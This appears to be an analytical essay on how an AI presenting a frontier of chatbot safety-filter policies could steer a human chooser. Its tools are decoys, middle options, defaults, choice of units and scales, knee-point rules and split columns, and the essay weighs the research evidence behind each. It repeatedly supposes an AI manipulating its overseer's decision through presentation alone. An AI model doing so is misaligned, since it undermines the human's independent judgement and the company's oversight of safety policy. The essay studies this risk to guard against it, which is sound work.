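An AI that looks for such a metric will usually find one. If each candidate metric is equally likely to favour D or D*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five favours D* is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97 percent.

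A decoy can work without being strictly dominated. Simonson reports that Huber and Puto showed this in 1983, and critics of the decoy effect provide one of the clearest examples. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) asked people at universities to choose between a $503 television with a picture quality of 8.0 and a $350 one with a quality of 5.5. Adding a third, at $339 with a quality of 3.5, raised the share of the $350 set from 33 to 57 percent when the researchers gave picture quality as a number. A dominance filter would have kept this decoy because it was $11 cheaper than the $350 set. The decoy may have made the $350 set look like a bargain, since $11 more bought two extra points of quality, while the next 2.5 points cost $153.

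A stricter filter could count small differences as ties. If it ignored differences in delay below 0.2 seconds, D would dominate D* again. Optimisation researchers call this epsilon-dominance and use it to thin large frontiers. But deciding how small a difference is negligible on each metric is a value judgement. An AI that sets the tolerances can use them to discard a policy whose small advantage matters to the human, so the human should set them, preferably before seeing any results.

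### Making an option the middle one

The AI can also steer without a decoy, using only options that some choosers would want. The middle option is B if the AI shows A, B and C, but D if it shows C, D and E. A chooser who is sure of her rate of 10 picks C both times. But people who are unsure how to weigh two attributes tend to favour the middle option. Simonson called this tendency the compromise effect.

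Simonson tested this with five calculators in the same pattern, each with more functions than the last but more likely to need repair. When the second calculator was in the middle of a set of three, 48 percent of students chose it, compared with 26 percent when it was at the end of a set that ran from the second to the fourth. For the fourth calculator, the share was 40 percent in the middle and 29 percent at the end. Across five kinds of product, the share choosing an option was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and 9 of the 11 differences were statistically significant.

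The second calculator's share was 22 points lower when it was at the end of the set than when it was in the middle. This is unexpected if everyone has a favourite on the scale and likes other options less the further they are from it. Under that assumption, anyone who picks the second calculator from the first three prefers it to the third, and therefore also to the fourth, so they should pick it again from the second, third and fourth. People who wanted the first calculator should also choose the second when the first is unavailable, so the second's share should be at least as high at the end of the set as in the middle.

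The AI could use this effect to break the chooser's tie between B and D. Adding A puts B in the middle, and adding E puts D there. She would choose neither A nor E, since both have a loss of 170. If the added option changes how she chooses between B and D, her choices violate independence. Whether the effect also violates regularity depends on how many people take the new option. Simonson expected a new extreme to draw some choices away from its neighbour, so he predicted only that the neighbour would gain relative to the other original option.

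A dominance filter cannot prevent any of this, because A and E are both on the frontier. The extreme option does not have to be available to have this effect. Half of Simonson's students chose an apartment 6 miles away over one that was in better condition but 11 miles away. When Simonson also described a closer, shabbier apartment that nobody could rent, the share choosing the one at 6 miles rose to 66 percent. An AI might get the same result by adding a row marked "not currently feasible". That row would steer the chooser through presentation alone, since the available policies would be the same.

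The AI can change which row is in the middle without leaving any out. C is in the middle of the full table. If the AI continues the pattern with a policy that refuses 32 percent and answers 5, and another that refuses 64 percent and answers 2.5, the middle row becomes D. A longer list can also make extreme options seem more acceptable. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies, with 9,671 participants in total, in which people chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets. Larger sets tend to have several extreme options at each end, so each one feels less extreme. Requiring the AI to show more rows therefore limits omission but leaves it some control over which row looks moderate.

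*Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (Chernev, 2004) reports three studies in which people saw an option with equal ratings on both attributes as the compromise, even when it wasn't the middle option. An AI that converts refusals and harmful answers into scores out of 100 could therefore make its preferred policy look like the compromise by choosing a conversion that gives it two equal scores.

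The compromise effect may be reasonable. The economist Emir Kamenica argued in 2008 that a shopper can learn from a product line what other customers want, so a shopper with average tastes may do well to buy the middle product. The chatbot company's chooser could reason the same way if the AI's rows reflected what other companies do. If the AI picked the rows for some other reason, this inference would mislead her. Kamenica's argument also can't easily explain Simonson's results, because the students saw the range of each attribute across the whole market. They knew that calculators had between 6 and 98 functions, yet they favoured the middle of sets that ran from 8 to 24 or from 24 to 40. Printing the full range beside the chatbot table might help, but this experiment suggests it would not be enough.

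### How well the effects replicate

The compromise effect is better supported. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) combined 142 experimental observations and found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others. The effect's size varied with the research methods, by up to three times the average. *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, a conference abstract by the same researchers, reported that an experiment's design mattered a great deal and the sample's characteristics very little. So the effect on a real frontier could be much larger or smaller than Simonson's 17.5 points.

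The decoy effect has been less reliable. Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies, and their results depended on how people learned about the options. When every attribute was a number, they found a significant decoy effect in four of five comparisons. When a picture or verbal description accompanied the numbers, the effect was significant in two of five. In 27 studies where people could taste, touch or see at least one attribute, or had it described only in words, they found no significant effect. Sometimes a decoy seemed to put people off the option it resembled. When the researchers added watered-down grape Kool-Aid to a choice between normal cherry and normal grape, normal grape's share fell from 53 to 39 percent, although the drop was just short of statistical significance.

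Frederick and colleagues also failed to repeat a famous result about magazine subscriptions. In the original study, 43 percent of one group of MBA students chose a print and web subscription over a cheaper web-only one. In a second group, which could also buy print alone for the same price as the combination, 72 percent chose the combination. When Frederick and colleagues offered the same choices to 256 picnickers, 26 percent chose the combination without the print-only decoy and 23 percent chose it with the decoy.

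Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect across 23 product classes and got only 11 reliable results. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect substantially smaller. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, found no effect.

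In a 2014 reply to critics, quoted by Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016), Huber, Payne and Puto say that a decoy has less influence on people who clearly prefer one of the two main options. They say the effect matters when preferences are weak, for example because the choice is unfamiliar. Crosetto and Gaudeul consider the whole literature limited because it has studied only people who are close to indifferent between the main options.

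The reply explains some of the failures. Three quarters of the picnickers chose the web-only subscription when there was no decoy, so most of them probably had a clear preference. A roughly even split between cherry and grape may mean that half the drinkers firmly prefer cherry and half grape, which would leave few people for a decoy to sway.

Weak preferences don't explain the results Frederick and colleagues got when they offered the same gambles in two formats. Their 791 participants chose between a 73 percent chance of $12 and a 28 percent chance of $33, and some also saw a decoy with a 28 percent chance of $30. When the probabilities were shown as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21 to 37 percent. When they were shown as shaded wheels, the share was 34 percent without the decoy and 35 percent with it. The decoy should have been easy to recognise as worse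 than the $33 gamble in both formats, since the two gambles had matching wheels and the prizes were still in dollars. So showing probabilities as numbers seems to contribute something beyond weak preferences, though it isn't clear what.

Real purchases suggest that the effect is small. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. The researchers took pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings, and compared their sales across shops and days with different selections. When one wine in a pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on sale, it gained roughly 1 percentage point relative to its rival. Nobody randomised the selections, and the researchers inferred what was on the shelves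 from what people bought. They also measured quality by ratings from a wine app, which many shoppers presumably never saw. The study is therefore better evidence about ordinary shopping than about choices made from a table that shows every number.

### Does a frontier table invite these effects?

A table of safety policies has most of the features that favour a decoy. It describes the options entirely in numbers, and Rath and Marupudi (2025), in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*, report a consensus that the effect is robust for numerical options. The chooser also has no experience of living with a filter that refuses 8 percent of legitimate requests.

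Plotting the frontier as a chart instead would probably not remove the problem. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three online experiments in which people chose between options plotted as points on a scatterplot. Two found good evidence of a decoy effect and one was inconclusive. This is some evidence against the idea that only printed numbers produce the effect. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023) distinguishes between quantitative and qualitative visual attributes, which may help explain the result. A point's position shows a quantity, whereas cherry and grape flavours differ in kind rather than amount.

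Having more options and attributes could weaken or strengthen the effect of an added option. Most experiments used three options and two attributes. Huber and colleagues expected dominance to be harder to notice in more complex sets, which would weaken a decoy. But they thought an attribute's range might matter more in such sets, because people can see it at a glance even in a crowded table.

Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction*, examined records from two laboratory studies of web search, where people choose from longer lists. They found that people clicked more often on a document when a similar but much less relevant one was nearby. They report increases of 36.3 and 21.7 percent in the likelihood of a click, but these figures are logistic regression coefficients, which correspond to increases of about 44 and 24 percent in the odds. The comparison also favoured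 documents with decoys. A document counted as having a decoy only if it was at least two grades more relevant than its neighbour, so the least relevant documents could appear only in the comparison group. The analysis did not adjust for relevance, so people may have clicked more on documents with decoys because those documents were more relevant.

Expertise does not reliably protect people from decoys. In 1999, Janet Schwartz and Gretchen Chapman found the effect in physicians who chose between medications described by their effectiveness and side effects. But the physicians were responding to written cases, and they might decide differently for a real patient. Simonson cites two studies in which people played one of their chosen gambles for real money, and both found a significant decoy effect. The stakes were tiny compared with those of a safety policy, though, and nobody appears to have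 tested either effect on officials choosing a policy they would have to enforce.

Higher stakes would probably make people think harder, but that may not help. When Simonson asked people to think aloud while choosing, those who picked the dominating or middle option tended to reason more elaborately and find the decision harder. This makes it unlikely that only careless people are susceptible, though it doesn't prove that deliberation causes the effects, since a hard choice can lead people both to deliberate longer and to look for a tiebreaker.

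Frederick and colleagues' results suggest that it might help to let the chooser read some of the requests that each policy refuses and some of the harmful ones it answers. She can judge a nurse's unanswered question about a dose more directly than "8 percent." But the AI would need a fair way to pick the examples, or it could steer her through those instead. The company could also ask her for an exchange rate before the AI shows any policies. If she says 15, B is better than D, and there is no tie for a decoy to break. If she can only say that the rate is between 5 and 20, the choice between B and D is still open, because B is better above 10 and D is better below it.

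## What does a marked default or starting point do?

An AI can leave all five policies in the table and still favour one, such as policy D, by marking it as the default or starting point. It can preselect D, so that D takes effect unless the chooser changes the setting. It can put a star beside D and let her select a policy herself. If the tool shows one policy at a time, it can open on D and let her explore from there. Most research on defaults is about preselection, so it applies less directly to a star or an opening screen.

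### Why people stay with a default

Keeping a preselected option takes less effort than changing it. It also takes less thought, because the chooser can decide whether D is good enough without comparing all five policies.

People can also take a default as a recommendation from whoever set it, as Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein argued in 2006. A chooser who trusts the AI may keep D because she assumes the AI had a reason for picking it, even if D was just the first policy it tested.

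Finally, a default gives people a reference point, and they may see every alternative as gains and losses from it. On a frontier, any move away from the default makes at least one metric worse. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated from choices between gambles that the median person weighs a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. Suppose the chooser weighs changes from the first policy the tool shows in the same way. Moving from B to C would prevent 40 harmful answers but refuse 2 percentage points more legitimate requests. At her rate of 10 harmful answers per percentage point, those refusals would count as 20, but as a loss they count as 45, so she stays at B. Moving from D to C would avoid refusals worth 40 but add 20 harmful answers, which also count as 45, so she stays at D. If the tool opens on A she moves only as far as B, and if it opens on E she moves only as far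 as D. She ends up with C, her best policy, only if she starts there. If she weighed losses less than twice as heavily as gains, she would reach C from any start.

A star next to an option saves the person choosing no effort, so it probably works mainly as advice. An opening screen can set a reference point even if she knows that the AI picked it at random. Preselecting an option can save her effort, act as advice, and set a reference point.

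### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets that compared people who had to opt out with people who had to opt in. The opt-out default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the average difference was 27 percentage points. If a large group would otherwise split evenly between options B and D, a gap of this size could mean that about 64 percent choose D when it is the default and 37 percent choose it when B is.

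The gap between two opposite defaults overstates the effect of either one compared with no default. The two effects can also differ in size. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts an experiment on organ donation in which 82 percent of people chose to donate when donation was the default, 42 percent when it was not, and 79 percent when they had to choose without a default. The default in favour of donating raised the rate by 3 points, while the default against it lowered the rate by 37.

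Default effects also vary widely. Of the 58 results that Jachimowicz and colleagues combined, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. Effects were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental choices. A more recent experiment, *Framing the Default*, found a weak to non-existent default effect in decisions about changing jobs and taking medication.

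Two trained coders rated how likely each study's design was to trigger each mechanism. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like an endorsement or like the status quo, although the status-quo result was only marginally significant under a different estimation method. Effort made no detectable difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that the ratings were rough and that few of the studies varied effort much. Effort can vary far more outside such studies. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* also cites an analysis of healthy eating in which making healthy food easier to reach worked better than labelling it. At the chatbot company, though, replacing D with C takes one click, so apparent advice and the reference point probably matter more than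 effort.

### The dispute over publication bias

These averages may be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that worked. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with trim and fill, a method that uses asymmetry in the published results to estimate how many studies are missing. The method added eight studies with larger effects than average, which raised the estimate to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about a related test because the results varied so much.

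*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had the largest effect of the nine techniques, at 0.62. That figure is not adjusted for publication bias, although the analysis found signs of it in the literature as a whole.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with methods that correct for publication bias, and the average effect fell to 0.04. It gave no separate figure for defaults, which belong to a category called "structure" along with changes to the effort involved, the range of options and the consequences. The corrected average for this category was 0.12, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0 to 0.43, and the data were about equally consistent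 with no effect and some effect. When the researchers used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. For nudges that provide information or help people carry out their intentions, the evidence was against any average effect. The paper's title is therefore too strong for defaults, but the reanalysis does not confirm the 0.62 either.

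Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They make an exception for defaults, but the evidence they cite for this is the 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it is not independent support.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining the full records of two organisations that run nudge trials for governments. Their 2022 comparison, summarised in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found that nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in studies published in academic journals but by only 1.4 points in 126 government trials covering 23 million people. They attributed most of the difference to selective publication and small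 samples in the academic studies. These averages combine many kinds of nudges, so they cannot show how much the effect of defaults shrinks, but a proportional reduction would cut the 27-point gap to about 4 points. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, argue that the 8.7-point average is meaningless because it combines results that are not comparable.

The dispute is now about what the corrected averages mean. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91 percent of the observed effects in the data are positive. To get an average near zero, the correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve and that many negative results went unpublished. The same data would also fit a lopsided distribution, in which most nudges do little and some do a lot. According to Replication Index, the models imply that the positive true effects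 average between 0.26 and 0.44. That range is only limited reassurance, because the positive half of any spread-out distribution averages above zero, but it does show that an average near zero is compatible with some nudges working well.

The variation in default effects matters more than the average when an AI is steering. A government choosing one default for everybody needs to know the typical effect, but an AI that presents options thousands of times could learn which defaults work on which people and use those.

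### Where interactive tools start

*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes several interactive tools for exploring a frontier step by step that start from different points. The reference-point method starts from the ideal point, an unattainable combination of the best value on every metric. NIMBUS asks the user which metrics should improve and which may get worse. Ceyhan starts it from the midpoint between the ideal point and the combination of the worst values on the frontier.

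For the chatbot company, the ideal point is 1 percent refused and 10 harmful requests answered, the worst values are 16 and 160, and the midpoint is 8.5 and 85. C beats the midpoint by 30 percent of the range on both metrics, and every other policy does worse than C on at least one. A tool that looks for the most even improvement on the midpoint would therefore start at C. But if the AI had never tested A, the worst value for harm would be 80, and C and D would tie under the same rule. So even with a fixed rule, the AI can still influence the starting point through its choice of which policies to test.

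There is less direct evidence on starting solutions than on preselection, and it is older. In 1997, John Buchanan and James Corner examined anchoring, the tendency to end up too close to where one began, in interactive methods. That year, Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius drew on practical experience and experiments to discuss how people behave when they use such tools. According to Ceyhan's summary, they report that the final selection may depend on the starting point and the path through the alternatives. People also tend to stop after only a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied or tired, or because they feel losses more than gains, as the chooser does when she stays at B. Korhonen and Wallenius also found that people make mistakes, return to options they had discarded, and learn preferences they did not start with. A person who stops early has had less chance to reconsider options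 or learn new preferences, so the starting point probably has more influence over her choice.

ParetoChat gives the user more control over where to begin. The user types a request in ordinary language, and an AI agent translates it into settings for a conventional optimiser, such as a weight for each objective. The tool then shows one solution and explains how it interpreted the request. The user can save or reject the solution, ask for one that falls between two earlier solutions, or request a summary.

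The agent still has to interpret the request, and Ceyhan's example shows how an early request can affect later results. A user looking for a delivery plan first asked for a balance between cost and speed, and got a plan costing €9,000 with an average delivery time of 36 minutes. The user then asked for something "around 30 minutes". There was a plan that averaged exactly 30 minutes, for €100,000, but the tool returned a 34-minute plan for €25,000. Ceyhan attributes this to the user's earlier interest in balanced solutions. The user found even €25,000 too expensive and saved a 35-minute plan for €14,000, so leaving out the 30-minute plan probably did no harm, but the user never learned that it was possible.

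Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with a language model playing the user instead of human participants. The model scored each solution with a hidden formula. ParetoChat's simulated user looked at five to seven solutions on average, compared with roughly nine to 25 for the other two methods, but often ended with a worse one. On problems with three objectives and a simple weighted score, it found the best solution in 1 of 30 runs. When Ceyhan told the simulated user to continue for at least 15 rounds, the number rose to 9. This suggests that stopping early can leave even a user whose values never change with a worse solution. The simulation cannot show whether the first solution changes what a person wants, because the formula stayed fixed.

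### A default against a decoy

Suppose the chatbot company already runs B, and the AI adds the decoy D* to draw the chooser towards D. The decoy then works against the chooser's tendency to keep the current policy. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou, 2021) tested a similar conflict. Its 211 participants, mostly students, each made one choice between lotteries for real money. Lottery A paid £2, £4 or £6. Lottery B had the same average payout and a higher top prize, but was riskier. The decoy was clearly worse than Lottery A but not clearly worse than Lottery B.

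In one version, participants received an envelope containing a card for lottery B two minutes before they chose. They could keep it or have an experimenter swap it for another.

| Version | Chose A (percent) | Chose B (percent) | Chose the decoy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 66 | 34 | not offered |
| Decoy added | 54 | 45 | 1 |
| Decoy added, B as default | 37 | 61 | 2 |

A's share fell with the decoy, though not significantly. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou conclude that status-quo bias, the tendency to keep what one already has, prevails over the decoy effect. Their strongest result compares the first version with the last, but those versions differ in both the decoy and the default. Only the default changes between the second version and the last, and there A's share fell by 17 points, with a p-value of 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for significance. An earlier pilot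 found an effect in the same direction but was also inconclusive. Because this decoy did not work, the experiment cannot show how a default would fare against a decoy that does.

Among participants who gave a usable reason for their choice, 31 percent in the first version mentioned the largest possible prize or a taste for risk, compared with 68 percent when B was the default. Only one person in the default version mentioned convenience. Most people who kept B seem to have thought about it and found a reason in its favour. At the chatbot company, someone who keeps the AI's default might likewise say sincerely that harmful answers matter most to her, and neither she nor her board would see that the default had influenced her. The effect might be smaller there, because a highlighted row is a weaker default than a ticket in one's hand.

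### Doing without a default

The simplest remedy is to mark no option. This works for a table, but a tool that shows one policy at a time has to show one of them first. Leaving out the mark also deprives the chooser of useful advice when the AI has good evidence for D. The AI could give her the evidence in words instead, but it can steer her with an argument too.

Telling people about a default does not seem to be enough to protect them from its influence. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review article, reports that nudges work about equally well whether or not people know about them. Their effect depends more on whether the person already wanted the option. This would protect a chooser who is sure how much of one thing she would trade for another, but not one who is still forming her preferences.

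A random start prevents the AI from favouring the same policy every time, but the starting point still influences each person. If the loss-averse chooser starts from a random row, she ends at B two times in five, at D two times in five and at C one time in five. By her original formula, her average loss is 96, compared with 80 if she always started at C. Randomising helps most when many people make separate choices, because their different starts can cancel out. A company that chooses one safety policy has only one random start. It could have her start once from A and once from E and compare the results, but she would have to do the work twice.

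A tool can also start away from the frontier. The interactive method NAUTILUS begins at a point that is clearly worse than the available solutions and moves towards the frontier while the user guides it. If the chatbot tool began at 16 percent refused and 160 answered, no policy would be worse than the starting point on either metric. The chooser would have no losses to weigh, and at her rate of 10 she would prefer C. But she has to guide the search before she has seen the options on the frontier, and she may tire before she reaches it.

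Forced choice removes preselection, since nothing takes effect until she selects a policy. In the organ donation experiment, it showed that most people were willing to donate, which the opt-in default had hidden. Forced choice takes more of her time, and if she has no view, she may simply pick the middle row or follow the star. It also needs a fallback in case she doesn't choose, and any policy that takes effect without her choice is itself a default.

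## How do metrics, units and scales move the choice?

Even when the AI's table shows all five policies and marks none of them, the AI has to choose units for the results. Going from C to D halves the number of harmful requests the chatbot answers. The AI could report this as a rise from 99.6 to 99.8 percent of harmful requests blocked, or as a fall from 4,000 to 2,000 harmful answers per million harmful requests. Anyone can convert one figure into the other, so if the chooser picks C after reading the first version and D after reading the second, the wording has steered her. The AI also chooses the range of each scale and which metrics to include.

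### Larger numbers make differences look larger

Burson, Larrick and Lynch (2009), in *Six of One, Half Dozen of the Other*, asked 106 undergraduates to compare two phone plans, one more reliable and the other cheaper. Some students saw dropped calls per 100 (4.2 against 6.5) and the price per year ($384 against $324). In this group, 53 percent preferred the cheaper plan and 31 percent the more reliable one. The others saw dropped calls per 1,000 (42 against 65) and the price per month ($32 against $27), and the preference reversed: 23 percent preferred the cheaper plan and 69 percent the more reliable one.

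Burson and colleagues think people notice the size of a numerical difference but don't correct enough for the scale. In one experiment, changing a scale reversed the majority preference between two film rental plans. Only 33 percent of students preferred the plan that cost more and offered more films when they saw the number of new films per week, but 56 percent preferred it when they saw the number per year. In a second experiment, 63 students said what they would pay for a film plan that was better or worse than average. They would pay $2.35 more for the better plan than for the worse one when they saw films per week, and $4.99 more when they saw films per year.

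*Fooled by numbers* (Pandelaere, 2011) describes similar results from five studies that Pandelaere ran with colleagues. In one, people chose among three home cinema systems, and the most expensive cost €50 more than the cheapest. Its quality rating was 0.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, or 50 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most expensive system was chosen by 16 percent of people who saw the 10-point scale and about 45 percent of those who saw the 1,000-point scale. In another study, students were more likely to take an apple instead of a chocolate bar when the experimenter gave the energy content in kilojoules rather than kilocalories, which makes the numbers about four times as large.

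The chatbot table already favours one column in this way. It gives refusals per 100 and harmful answers per 10,000, so the harm column has the larger differences at the lenient end. If both columns used rates per 10,000, the step from C to D would raise refusals from 400 to 800 and lower harmful answers from 40 to 20, and a stricter filter would probably look less attractive.

Pandelaere also points out that a presenter can shrink a relative difference by counting the opposite outcome. Refusals double from C to D, from 4 to 8 percent, while requests served fall only from 96 to 92 percent. An AI steering the chooser toward D could therefore report requests served and harmful answers per million. To steer the chooser toward C, it could report refusals per million and the percentage of harmful requests blocked.

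Someone choosing from a frontier table is probably susceptible to the unit effect, because the table shows the options side by side. *The role of evaluation mode on the unit effect* (Schley, Lembregts and Peters, 2017) found that units mattered more when people compared options side by side than when they saw them one after another. Being good with numbers may not help. Burson and colleagues expected the effect to be larger in people who are bad with numbers. But *Is bigger always better* (Cadario and colleagues, 2016) found the effect in car advertisements that gave carbon emissions, and reports that highly numerate people may be more prone to it.

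Some of the influence may be reasonable, because a unit can carry information. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) found that people draw different conclusions from the same quantity depending on whether the speaker expresses it in coarse or fine units. A chooser who reads "4,000 per million" might assume that the AI tested about a million requests, and she would be misled if it tested only 10,000.

### When equal steps are not equal

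Converting "per 10,000" to "per million" multiplies every number by 100, so the differences between policies keep their relative sizes. Some conversions, such as miles per gallon to gallons per 100 miles, change those relative sizes. Suppose a town can replace 100 cars that get 15 miles per gallon with cars that get 19, or 100 cars that get 34 with cars that get 44. If each car travels 10,000 miles a year, the first change saves about 14,000 gallons a year and the second about 6,700. In an online experiment, 75 percent of the people who saw only miles per gallon chose the second change, even though the stated goal was to save fuel. In another group, who also saw gallons per 100 miles, 64 percent chose the first.

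The chatbot's equivalent would be the number of harmful requests it receives for each one it answers. This is 62.5 for A, 125 for B, 250 for C, 500 for D and 1,000 for E. On this scale, the step from D to E looks by far the largest and the step from A to B looks the smallest, even though D to E prevents only 10 harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests and A to B prevents 80.

Replacing a misleading metric can cause a new problem if the new numbers are small. The University of Michigan's *Sticky issue with numbers fuels gas mileage confusion* describes experiments by Aribarg and Burson on gallons per 100 miles. The differences between cars looked smaller on that scale, and people lost interest in the efficient car. They made more fuel-efficient choices when the researchers emphasised gallons per 10,000 miles. This is consistent with the result about the town's cars. The town only wanted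 to save fuel, so people had to find the larger saving. A car buyer also has to decide how much the saving is worth.

### Why the range of options matters

Software often rescales each metric so that the best option shown scores 0 and the worst scores 1, then weights the metrics and adds them up. When a metric's range changes, the distance from 0 to 1 stands for a different amount, so the weights have to change too.

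If the AI shows all five policies, refusals range from 1 to 16 percent and harmful answers from 10 to 160. The chooser counts each percentage point of refusals as 10 points of loss and each harmful answer as 1, so each range is worth 150 points and she should weight the two metrics equally. If the AI shows only A, B and C, refusals range from 1 to 4 percent and harmful answers from 40 to 160. The ranges are now worth 30 and 120 points, so she should give refusals 20 percent of the weight and harmful answers 80 percent. She picks C with these new weights, but B if she keeps the equal ones.

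When ranges change, people tend to adjust their weights less than the theory requires, as von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found in the experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that their average adjustment was 0.34 on an index where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is the full adjustment. If the chooser made only a third of the correction, her weight on refusals would fall from 50 to 40 percent, but she would pick C only if it fell below 33 percent.

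Monat gives an example in which rescaling distorts a choice. A buyer who puts 70 percent of the weight on price compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. After rescaling, the cheapest car gets full marks for price and the most expensive gets none. The cheapest car wins with 7 points out of 10. The most expensive gets 3, although it costs only $200 more and is better on fuel economy, performance and style.

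The mistake may lie in the software rather than in people's answers. Monat argues that when people say how important something is, they usually mean its importance in general, and they are reluctant to change that for each new set of options. The software then applies that general judgment to a scale that depends on which options it shows.

### The knee point

An AI can introduce the same error without asking for weights by recommending the knee point. This is the option on the frontier after which a further gain on one metric means giving up much more of the other, so it looks like a sensible place to stop. One way to find it is to rescale both metrics over the options shown, as above, and pick the option with the smallest sum of the two rescaled values. On a chart with rescaled axes, this option lies furthest below the straight line joining the two ends of the frontier.

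| Options shown | A | B | C | D | E | Knee | Exchange rate implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.00 | C | 10 |
| A to C | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | – | – | B | 40 |
| C to E | – | – | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | D | 2.5 |
| A to E, logarithmic axes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none | – |

C appears in every version of the table but is the knee in only one, because the rule's exchange rate (last column) changes with the policies included. Adding the two rescaled scores treats the whole range of refusals as exactly as bad as the whole range of harmful answers, so the rule assumes an exchange rate equal to the range of harmful answers divided by the range of refusals. With all five policies this is 150/15, or 10, which happens to be the chooser's own rate. With A, B and C it is 120/3, or 40, and with C, D and E it is 30/12, or 2.5.

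Adding options can also move the knee. Adding the two stricter policies (32 and 64 percent refused) puts D in the middle of the table, lowers the implied rate to 2.5, and moves the knee from C to D. In each of these examples the knee is the middle row, so the compromise effect would also push the chooser toward it.

On logarithmic axes, each doubling takes up the same distance. Since every step in the example doubles one metric and halves the other, the five policies lie on a straight line with no knee. Logarithmic axes suit someone who cares about proportional changes, while ordinary axes suit someone who cares about the number of requests. Testing the chatbot cannot show which of these matters.

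The rule "the AI recommends the knee" is therefore not neutral, even though it sounds like a fact about the frontier. It includes an exchange rate, which the AI can change by choosing the rows and the axes. An AI that always follows the rule can still recommend B, C or D.

### Splitting one concern into several

The number of columns matters too. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three, four, five or six metrics that together covered three objectives, so some objectives had more detail than others. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several ways of asking for weights, but it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgements of whole options.

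Suppose the AI replaces the chatbot's harm column with separate columns for fraud, weapons and self-harm, and each type of harm falls in the same proportion from policy to policy. Someone who weights every column equally now gives harm 75 percent of the weight instead of 50. Over the five policies, this lowers her implied exchange rate from 10 to about 3.3, and her best policy changes from C to D. If the AI instead splits the refusals column into columns for medical, legal and security questions, her rate rises to 30 and she picks B.

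People may start by weighting every column equally, even though most wouldn't keep those weights. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) models the bias by assuming that people begin with equal weights within each group of metrics and then adjust too little. Weber and colleagues think instead that describing a concern in detail makes it easier to notice and recall. If Jacobi and Hobbs are right, grouping the columns would reduce the bias, because a chooser who first weighs harm as a whole against refusals as a whole would start from 50 percent each, however many columns the AI later puts under each heading.

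How strongly this affects any one person is less certain. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) shows that average weights in large groups tend towards equality and do not describe individuals. An average can therefore suggest a bias that many people in the group don't have. The 1988 result gives a company with one chooser a reason to check the columns, but the company can't use it to predict how strongly she will be affected.

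An AI can also give a concern extra columns without dividing it, by reporting the same quantity in several ways. Ungemach, Camilleri and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Translated Attributes as Choice Architecture*, using fuel economy, which a label can give as annual fuel cost, gallons per 100 miles or a greenhouse gas rating. These measures are almost perfectly correlated, so a shopper who counts the columns each car wins will lean towards the efficient car when the label includes more of these measures.

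Ungemach and colleagues argue that an extra column can also remind people of something they care about, and they call this a signpost. A greenhouse gas rating should then matter most to people who already hold environmental values, and across three experiments they found evidence that it does. They think steering people by the number of columns may be a trick, while reminding them of their own goals helps them. That distinction seems fair. If adding a "safety grade" column moves even people who care little about safety towards D, they are probably counting columns rather than being reminded of a goal.

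### How a proxy settles a value question

Each column is also a proxy for something harder to measure. The company counts "legitimate requests refused" because it cares about people who needed help and didn't get it.

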